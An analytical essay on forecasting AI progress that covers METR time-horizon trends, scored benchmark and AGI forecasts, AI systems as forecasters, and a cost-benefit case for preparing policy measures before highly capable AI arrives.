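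In this example, a slowdown would show up sooner than an acceleration. After one more year, the levelling curve is at half the exponential curve. The faster curve takes three years to reach twice the exponential curve, and by then even the exponential curve gives a horizon of about seven years of full-time work, which METR would struggle to measure.

The real data behave much like the invented curves. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four shapes to METR's results up to GPT-5.2 and estimated when each would reach a horizon of 125 years. The exponential curve reaches it in July 2032 on average, with a 95% interval from June 2031 to October 2033. An accelerating curve reaches it in December 2029, with an interval from July 2028 to March 2032. The levelling curve almost never reaches a horizon of even one month. Each interval assumes that its own curve is the right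 one, so the exponential curve's interval of a little over two years leaves out the uncertainty about which curve is right.

A METR researcher replied that the early data, which go back to GPT-2 in 2019, would probably favour exponential or slightly faster growth. The author then refitted the curves with those data, and the curves still fitted about equally well. The time horizons measured since then rule out very low ceilings, but not a ceiling of a few hundred hours.

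A closer fit to past data doesn't show which curve will forecast best either. One of the six formulas that Nagy and colleagues tested combined Moore's law with Wright's. It matched past costs well but forecast so badly that they removed it from the final comparison. Because the data offer so little guidance, forecasters have to choose a curve for other reasons, such as whether they expect AI to speed up AI research or chips to run short. That choice can affect the forecast more than everything else. METR points out that in the AI Futures Model, one setting for how quickly successive doublings become easier can move the arrival of the Automated Coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

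Some technologies in Farmer and Lafond's tests changed trend, so the errors they measured include the effects of ordinary trend breaks, even though their formula doesn't model them. Their correction for runs of good and bad years may partly account for such breaks, since it is larger than the typical run they found in individual technologies. But apart from computer hardware, almost nothing in their sample helps to design its own successor, as AI increasingly does. Their results are therefore little help in estimating how likely a trend break from that cause is.

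### When the unit stops meaning the same thing

Electricity is an easy case for forecasters because a kilowatt-hour is the same amount of energy in any decade. Farmer and Lafond contrast it with television sets, which improved so much that the price of "one television" refers to different things in different years. AI benchmarks have this problem too, and it may be severe for time horizons once they reach months or years.

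Most human work that lasts for months involves other people. A three-year horizon could therefore mean that a model can replace a person on a three-year project if a manager gives it the usual feedback, or that it can do the whole project alone. According to METR's note, there is no right answer, because none of METR's tasks involve repeated exchanges with a person. Even if a forecast of a three-year horizon in 2031 is right, an employer could still be unsure whether the model can do the job.

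The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks done by looking at a computer screen and operating it than for software tasks, and put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Using a software forecast for work in general can therefore cause a larger error than ten years of random shocks, for which the typical error in the first table is a factor of 27.

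More data on past horizons would not remove this doubt, because the error formula gives a range in hours, and that range is only as meaningful as hours are as a measure.

### How much evidence is behind a probability

Suppose two people each estimate a 50% chance that an AI agent will complete its next task of a certain kind. The first has watched it succeed at 50 of 100 such tasks, while the second has never seen it attempt one. The agent then completes five such tasks in a row. If both considered every success rate equally likely before seeing any attempts, the first should now estimate 52% and the second 86%.

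Their original answers were equally good grounds for a small bet on the next task. But the second person should change their mind more readily than the first, and a bare "50%" doesn't show this. The difference matters to anyone who could wait and learn more before deciding, because the second person's estimate may change a lot in a month.

Forecasts of advanced AI mostly rest on little evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes a large survey of experts about when machines will outperform people at every task. The median answer was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. Asking about the same event in different ways can also move answers by 10 to 15 years, which would not usually happen if the opinions were based on a lot of evidence. Sarma and colleagues add that people with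 similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions, and that the field has too few forecasts whose outcomes are known to show whose probabilities deserve trust.

Strong new evidence may justify a big revision even when the old estimate was well supported. Lifland and colleagues moved their dates sharply earlier after METR's study of Anthropic. How far others should follow depends on what evidence they have seen themselves. A METR researcher and an outside reader might both think it 70% likely that Anthropic's progress has sped up by at least half, but the researcher has looked at the internal data and the reader is relying on METR's judgment. If METR found a serious mistake in one piece of redacted evidence, the researcher would know what evidence was left, while the reader might have to redo the estimate from scratch. Even people with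 access face uncertainty, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Forecasts of older technologies give some reason for caution about treating agreement between methods as extra evidence. Sarma and colleagues, for example, think the signal is stronger because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the errors of Moore's law, which uses time, and Wright's law, which uses production. In the vast majority of cases, the errors had the same sign and a similar size. Nagy and colleagues found that production usually grew exponentially, so forecasts from both laws extended much the same history.

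Training compute has grown at a fairly steady rate, so forecasts based on dates and forecasts based on compute will tend to agree as long as that continues, but they will also tend to be wrong at the same time. Survey respondents and traders read the same charts, so their agreement adds some evidence, but less than if they had worked from separate sources.

### Why a vague forecast can be a confident one

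Farmer and Lafond estimated from data up to 2013 about a 5% chance that solar panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. They were far less sure how much the price would fall. Their central forecast was a fall of a little over 80%, and the settings they used imply a typical error in the 2030 price of a factor of 2.8 in either direction.

The next table repeats the calculation for time horizons, using the older, slower doubling time of seven months, six yearly changes and a one-year error of a factor of 2. It compares the coarse claim that the best models' horizon will be at least ten times today's with the more precise claim that it will be within a factor of 2 of the trend.

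| Claim | After five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| At least ten times today's horizon | 97% | Over 99% |
| Within a factor of 2 of the trend | 28% | 17% |

The coarse claim is so likely because the trend predicts that the horizon will grow 380-fold in five years. Even if that forecast is 38 times too high, the horizon will still have grown tenfold. The precise claim becomes less likely with each additional year, but the coarse claim becomes more likely because the expected growth increases faster than the typical error.

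These percentages are too high because they allow only for random shocks around a steady trend. If there is also a 15% chance that growth levels off before the horizon has grown tenfold, the five-year figures fall to about 82% and 24%. They would be lower still for someone who thinks levelling off is more likely, or who expects governments to stop AI development. The 15% has to come from judgments about chips, money, research and policy, because it can't be derived from the formula or the technology studies.

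The coarse claim also holds up well despite the disagreement about real work. Even if horizons on real work double only once a year, they will grow 32-fold in five years. Naam and his critics could therefore both accept that AI agents in 2031 will handle research tasks at least ten times longer than they do now, while disagreeing about whether those tasks will amount to a day's work or many years of work.

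Even a coarse forecast must be specific enough to turn out false. "AI will be far beyond today's models" is too vague to check, because almost any improvement would satisfy someone. A better forecast is that by the end of 2031 a public model will complete half of a set of software projects that each take a skilled person 270 hours, ten times the current horizon. METR could collect such projects now, time people on them and keep them out of training data. A forecaster can reasonably be confident about that result without knowing whether models will reach it in 2027 or 2030, or whether they will be able to run a building site by 2031.

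## How earlier forecasts of AI have fared

The best-known early forecasts of AI gave dates that were far too early. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, and they still can't.

Simon had helped write a program that proved theorems in logic, and he expected programs to match the rest of human thought soon after. He had no trend to extrapolate, because nobody was scoring programs on the same test year after year. His error is therefore weak evidence against extrapolation, but it is a good reason not to assume that AI will soon do everything else well just because it has become very good at mathematics.

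Prominent people still make predictions like Simon's. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) checks some of the most publicized ones. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, four were wrong, including Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The one correct prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad by 2025. The site selects predictions that drew a lot of publicity, so its 20% success rate doesn't apply to forecasters in general.

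### Contests on benchmark scores

Since 2021, forecasters of test scores have mostly made the opposite mistake. In August 2021, Steinhardt's research group set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accurate probabilities. The forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks as of the end of June in each of the next four years.

*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports the first results. The forecasters expected scores of 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. The actual scores were 50.3% and about 68%, both far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. Progress was also somewhat faster than forecast on understanding videos, but somewhat slower on recognising images altered to fool the model.

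The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began. Measured in log-odds, it rose about four times as far as the forecasters expected, so drawing a straight line through low scores doesn't fully explain their error. However, the 50.3% result came out on the day of the deadline. A day earlier, the best score was still about 7%, and their forecast would have looked too optimistic. Their longer-range forecast is a fairer test. They expected a little over 50% in 2025, and models reached that level three years early.

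Hypermind's website limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, which may explain part of the miss. Lifland, who took part, thought the limit might account for his error on MMLU but probably not his error on MATH. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score without that limit. The 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

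Some forecasters did much better the next year. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) scores Steinhardt's forecasts and those of others. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result at the 66th. Metaculus users did slightly better than he did, while Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. Steinhardt had listed in advance ways the MATH score might improve, such as larger models and better prompts, and most of them happened. He forgot that developers would also train larger models on more data.

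The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was broader. Its 169 participants were either experts on a subject or *superforecasters*, generalists with an excellent record on earlier questions, mostly about politics and economics. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease, and tried to persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the first 38 questions with known answers. The table gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

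| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold medal in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But better language models make all four more likely, so the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the smallest of the separate probabilities. The superforecasters were clearly too pessimistic, but the four misses may be little more evidence of this than a single miss would be.

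They weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did.

The tournament offers some support for extrapolation. Across the 38 questions, individual participants failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, but there was no sign that it beat the rule either. However, many of the questions were about things that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen, and a simple rule does well on those.

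### Todd's comparison over 18 months

Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and Todd himself with what happened up to October 2026. The forecasts in his *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, written for 80,000 Hours, were among those that proved too slow. Most of the others come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute that Todd joined in August 2025.

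| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue, at a yearly rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
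| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

On LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd's forecast was well above average. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert forecast a score of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems. This is lower than Todd's 53%, perhaps because the platform keeps changing its problems. On either figure, models reached the score forecast for 2030 about five years early.

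Todd thinks superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while experts did somewhat better and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When company leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18.

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a small step, when it is about as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. He thinks he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025.

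Other forecasters also seem to have chosen the slow trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a panel's forecasts, made in April and May 2026, of the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. That implies a doubling time of about seven months, which was METR's estimate in 2025, although METR had published a figure of 131 days in January 2026. Before the survey closed, METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

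The same experts gave 2030 as their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours. From a starting point of 1.5 hours, this implies a doubling time of about 21 months. Even on the seven-month trend, models would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. The experts therefore expected the old trend to slow down a lot, and soon.

Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and for most groups he gives only the central estimate, which is not enough to judge calibration. For his own panel forecasts, he counts three results inside his intervals and two far above them. If those were 80% intervals, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of five about one time in four. The evidence that most forecasters underestimated the pace of progress is stronger than the ranking of who underestimated it most, because several of the misses were large while the differences between groups were smaller.

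### A mathematics forecast that was 28 years late

The largest forecasting error in Todd's comparison was about mathematical research. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Their median answer was about 2054.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. A computer checked the proof. Ten weeks later, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem and probably the most famous problem in mathematics. The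 proof is 17 million lines of code, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026).

The researchers' median date was 2054, but they may still have thought 2026 was possible. A more damaging forecast came in the summer of 2026, when the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). Todd had estimated a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a bigger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

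People inside OpenAI were surprised as well. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the company set an unreleased model on all six open Millennium Prize problems on 1 September, after rumours that someone had solved two of them. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI. The agents worked for about 88 hours and used millions of dollars' worth of computing on Navier-Stokes alone. An outsider could have tested every public model that summer and still failed to predict the date of the result, because it depended on a model that had been in training only since late August and on OpenAI's decision to spend that much on an attempt.

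### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between about 15 and 40 hours. In early March she called this forecast much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Agents had also written a working web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run), which would take a person weeks or months, although the instructions were unusually precise. With ten months left in the year, she no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of 24-hour tasks in December.

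Her January forecast was only slightly above the long-run trend because she wasn't sure the faster recent trend was real. Todd describes nearly the same mistake. Her new guess was over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

In November, METR measured up to 27 hours, close to Cotra's January median and far below her revised guess. METR had moved to new and harder tasks by then, so the result isn't a fair test of either forecast. Cotra also thinks agents that reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage some much larger software projects by dividing up the work.

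The AI Futures Project has also revised its dates repeatedly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 between January and April 2026. He shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Because Opus 4.6 impressed him, he also cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. By August his median was November 2027.

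A forecaster who expects to revise a forecast again in the same direction should make that revision now. A long run of revisions in one direction is therefore a sign of bias, though two or three in a row could easily be chance.

### What forecasters got right

Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right. He had written in 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. This was easier to forecast than a benchmark score, because a large economy usually changes little over 18 months. But forecasters who had corrected for past errors by moving every date earlier would have been more accurate about mathematics and programming and less accurate about jobs.

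The errors also differ in size. Superforecasters' revenue forecast was about half a year too slow, while the experts' forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro was about five years too slow. Revenue depends on customers, contracts and chip supply, which probably change more gradually than the score on a hard test. AI revenue is also the only quantity on which Todd thinks he may have been too optimistic. His median forecast for the leading companies was $225 billion by the end of 2026.

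### Dates for human-level AI

Forecasters disagree most about when AI will match people at nearly all mental work, a level many call *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). By April 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, according to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). A year later, the median forecast was 2050 among experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and 2047 among superforecasters. These forecasts differ partly because they define AGI differently.

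| Forecasters | Event | Condition | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | Most panellists agree that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | It happens before 2100 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | Science continues undisrupted | 2047 |
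| The same researchers | Machines could fully automate every occupation | Science continues undisrupted | 2116 |
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather rely only on AI researchers than employ the best human ones | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 |

The panel's strict definition requires the AI to be on sale, do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. A model that transforms programming and science but does badly at one kind of office work would not qualify.

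The dates of 2050 and 2047 also leave out the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, which the median panellist put at 20%. Assuming it arrives before 2100, the experts gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% to remove that assumption lowers the chance by 2039 to 20%, and puts the date by which the chance reaches 50% at about 2057. This is approximate, because it combines the medians of two separate questions.

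Panellists were also forecasting what most of the panel would agree on, which is slightly different from forecasting whether AGI will exist. The Forecasting Research Institute had earlier presented answers to another question of this type as if they were plain probabilities. It revised its report after critics pointed out the error, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

Definitions don't fully explain the gap, though. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The panel's experts gave a fairly similar outcome only a 20% chance by 2039. Waiting for a product to go on sale, and for most panellists to agree about it, might add a few years but probably not eleven. The panel answered in April and May, before the mathematics results and METR's study of Anthropic, so a new survey might show a smaller gap.

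People also give inconsistent answers about very similar events. In Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2,778 researchers put the two events in the table 69 years apart, even though machines that could outperform people at every task could presumably do every job. The researchers also gave 2047 for outperforming people at every task, including physical ones, the same year the superforecasters gave for non-physical work alone. Such dates are probably better evidence of how soon people expect AI to be very powerful than of when it will pass a particular test.

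If company leaders' long-range forecasts are off by the same proportion as their short-range ones, an event they expected within five years of April 2025 would arrive between 2030 and 2040. But nobody has tested the six-to-18-month rule on forecasts that long. Company leaders see unreleased models, which helps them forecast the next year more than the next ten, and they benefit from high investor expectations.

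### What a short record shows about longer forecasts

Nearly all of these scored forecasts covered only one to three years, and forecasters who are accurate over that period may not be accurate over ten. In the tournament, people's short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on risks over the next 75 years. The next large group of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

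The scored forecasts are also not independent of each other. Scores on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the olympiad rose faster than expected, as did time horizons, partly because of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Forecasts about these abilities are also the easiest to score. The record therefore counts the same surprise many times and includes very few tests of progress in nursing, management or construction. It is good evidence that forecasters were too slow to accept the faster trend after 2024, but weak evidence that they will underestimate progress in the 2030s. By then most of them may expect the faster trend to continue, just as limits on chips and money begin to slow it.

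Research on forecasting in other fields offers limited help. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a 2019 review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser concluded that past studies reveal little about how well forecasting can work ten or more years ahead. Most of the old forecasts were too vague to score and lacked probabilities, and the difficulty of the questions was hard to judge. The best evidence on skilled forecasters came from questions that mostly resolved within about a year.

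Philip Tetlock, known for his research on superforecasters, and colleagues published a rare test of long-range forecasts in 2023. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters had estimated the chances that countries would acquire nuclear weapons or that borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also fell faster as forecasts reached further ahead. The researchers had chosen subjects that change slowly to give the forecasters a fair chance. AI changes much faster, so these results are closer to a best case for AI forecasts than to a typical one.

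In 2021 Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario of the next five years of AI. Nardo (2026) finds in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the scenario's technical predictions held up. Kokotajlo foresaw that text predictors would become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves, then agents, and that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But his predictions about politics and culture mostly failed. People remember this scenario partly because it did well, and nobody has counted the similar forecasts that failed.

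Nardo argues that such forecasters did well by taking trends on a logarithmic chart seriously, even when the result sounded like science fiction. That method works less well for politics, which Nardo expects to shape AI more and more. If so, forecasts for 2031 or 2036 will increasingly depend on the subjects that forecasters have predicted worst.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now forecast too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, compares AI models with superforecasters on questions about real events. In August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with a company that makes AI forecasters, thinks language models are now close to the best human forecasters, a year after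 writing that they couldn't compete.

Not everyone agrees that AI has caught up with the best human forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's contests and other research, puts professional forecasters ahead of AI, which does about as well as Metaculus users' combined forecast. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* disputes earlier claims that AI was about to overtake superforecasters and recommends combining the two. Good Judgment has an interest in this conclusion because it sells superforecasters' services. AI has nevertheless improved faster than some people expected. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports that the statistician Nate Silver thought AI would take 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two.

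AI systems that forecast ordinary questions well have not done as well at forecasting AI progress. They were as wrong as people about the Millennium problems, and Alexander writes that both have underestimated AI every year. This is perhaps because AI models learn from what people have written, and most of it assumed slower progress.

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. The best model picked the right technical approach from four options 79% of the time. But when asked whether an advance would happen by a given date, all six scored close to chance, and always answering "no" would have beaten all of them. The models also predicted dates that were too late, by an average of 5 to 36 months.

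The late dates are weaker evidence of bias than they seem, because every advance in that part of the test had happened by March 2026. The test left out advances that will take until 2030. A well-calibrated forecaster who was unsure whether an advance was one year away or five would also predict dates that were too late on average, if judged only on the advances that came quickly. The newest model tested was GPT-5.4, and later models may do better.

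No AI forecaster has a five-year record, because language models have made serious forecasts for only about three years. A partial substitute would be to train a model only on text from before 2016 and have it forecast 2021 and 2026. But the people running the test would know the answers and might choose questions or methods that happened to work.

Planning for 2031 also requires *conditional forecasts*, such as how capable AI models will be if governments restrict the sale of chips. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI had since improved on conditional questions but was still worse than the best human forecasters.

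The institute is now testing AI on questions about cause and effect using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, then compare the decision's true effect with the AI's forecast. They can't rerun the world's chip supply in this way, so the tests can show whether an AI understands such questions but not whether its forecast for 2031 is right.

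## The argument for preparing before the systems exist

Governments and AI companies have to decide whether to prepare for much more capable AI while forecasters still disagree about when it will arrive and what it will be good at. The case for starting now has four premises:

1. There is a real chance that very capable AI systems will arrive within the next five to ten years.
2. Some protective measures take longer to put in place than the warning people will get.
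3. People can do useful work on those measures before the systems exist.
4. Preparing early costs little compared with being late.

Preparing early does not require knowing exactly when these systems will arrive. Steinhardt described GPT-2030 partly so that people would be less surprised by future models. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI that speeds up research could bring a century of technological progress within a few years. Governments would then face a series of decisions that are hard to reverse, for example about new weapons of mass destruction or the moral status of digital beings.

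The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an *evidence dilemma* for policymakers. AI's abilities change quickly, but evidence about its risks builds up slowly. Policymakers may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma favours acting early only for someone who also thinks that acting too late is much worse than acting too early.

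### Lead time and warning time

*Lead time* is the time between deciding on a protective measure and having it working. *Warning time* is the time between convincing evidence that a capability is coming and its arrival. Suppose a measure takes six years and the evidence comes two years ahead. A government that waits for the evidence will be ready four years after the capability arrives, regardless of the arrival date. The table compares waiting with starting at the end of 2026.

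| System arrives at the end of | Years without protection if work starts now | Years without protection if the government waits for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 4 | 4 |
| 2031 | 1 | 4 |
| 2034 | 0 | 4 |
| 2036 | 0 | 4 |

In the first row the evidence is arriving now, so the two policies do not differ. For a slow measure, starting now gains more if the system arrives in 2034 than if it arrives in 2028, although people often treat an early arrival date as the best reason to prepare. A government that expects the system in 2028 should mostly look for faster measures.

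Lead times vary widely. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to get from proposal to law. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a much quicker measure. In February 2026 the company aimed to become at least as good at finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty, a programme that pays people for finding such flaws. It had only "moderate confidence" of success, but by its own judgment it met the goal in October, after less than eight months and almost three months ahead of its target. A year's warning would be enough for measures this quick.

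Advances in AI sometimes come with almost no warning. The best forecasters put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem in 2026 at 5% only weeks or months before it did so. Anthropic warned investors on 26 October 2026, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own development until afterwards. A week later, according to Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, it added that this had already happened.

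Warning times may also be getting shorter, since Kinniment and colleagues find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, gives an example from METR, which tried to repeat its experiment on programmers' speed with AI tools from late 2025. Because the tools had improved, participants didn't want to risk having to do their normal work without AI. They dropped out or changed which tasks they worked on, which made the improvement harder to measure.

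How much warning people get also depends on what they find convincing. Someone who trusts trend extrapolation has already had years of warning about AI agents, while someone who needs to see the finished system first will get none. The chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 the warming that human carbon dioxide emissions would cause. Cotra roughly estimates that it took another eighty years for anything like a scientific consensus to form.

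### When an early start is worth the cost

Suppose that preparing early uses 5 units of resources, and that being ready when the system arrives saves 100. Preparing early is worthwhile if the chance that it produces that saving is more than 5%, since 5% of 100 is 5.

That threshold is low, but p is the chance that three things all happen: the system arrives within the period, the measure would otherwise have come too late, and the measure works. If those chances are 40%, 50% and 25%, p is 5% and preparing only breaks even. A forecaster can therefore be right that very capable AI is fairly likely by 2036 and still recommend measures that aren't worth their cost.

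Early measures can also do harm, for instance by pushing developers towards a more dangerous way of building AI. If the chance of harm is q and its size is H, preparing is worthwhile when 100p is greater than 5 + qH. The table shows how large p has to be to meet this condition.

| Chance that the measure does harm | Required p if the harm costs 50 | Required p if the harm costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
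| 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% | 15% |
| 20% | 15% | 25% |
| 50% | 30% | 55% |

The last figure is impossible to reach, because a measure that does harm half the time can help at most half the time. Such a measure is not worth taking at this price, however likely the system is. The 5% bar applies only to measures that are close to harmless.

A government can often start preparing without committing to the whole cost. Suppose there is a 20% chance that p is 20% and an 80% chance that it is zero, and a year of work will show which. The average value of p is 4%, so paying the full 5 now loses 1 on average. If the first year costs only 1, and the government pays the other 4 only if the work shows that p is 20%, the expected gain is 0.2 × (20 − 4) − 1, or 2.2.

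Waiting a year before spending anything would be better still if the delay did no damage, with an expected gain of 0.2 × (20 − 5), or 3. Starting now is better only if there is more than about a 27% chance that the delay would make the measure too late. The case for starting early therefore depends heavily on lead times, which people debate much less than arrival dates.

All these costs are invented, and nobody has good figures for AI. The US government has for years required insurers to estimate the losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes that it do the same for the most severe AI risks. Such estimates would still involve a lot of judgment, but they would at least show whether being late is likely to cost twice as much as preparing or a thousand times as much.

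### Whether the probabilities are good enough for policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to using such probabilities at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Forecasters can't count similar past events, because there aren't any, or calculate the chance from a theory, because nobody has a suitable one. That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guesswork expressed in numbers. They also think a government should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

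Their criticism is about extinction, while the first premise is only about whether very capable systems will arrive. Forecasters can base their estimates of that on trends and some scored forecasts, and even the cautious experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave about a 20% chance that AI will outperform top professionals at nearly all non-physical work by 2039. But p also includes the chance that the systems would do great damage and the chance that the measure would prevent it. There is hardly any record for estimating those two numbers, so the objection is much stronger for them.

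How much the uncertainty about p matters depends on what the measure costs. If careful people's estimates of p range from 10% to 60%, they can all support a measure that is worthwhile if p is at least 5%. A measure that costs ten times as much needs a p of at least 50%, so the same people will disagree about it. Unreliable probabilities are therefore a good reason to reject expensive measures but a weak reason to reject cheap ones. If some estimates are as low as 0.1%, people will disagree about even the cheap measure.

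A government that refuses to estimate p and waits is still acting as if p were too low to justify the cost of preparing. It has no better evidence for this than its critics have for the opposite.

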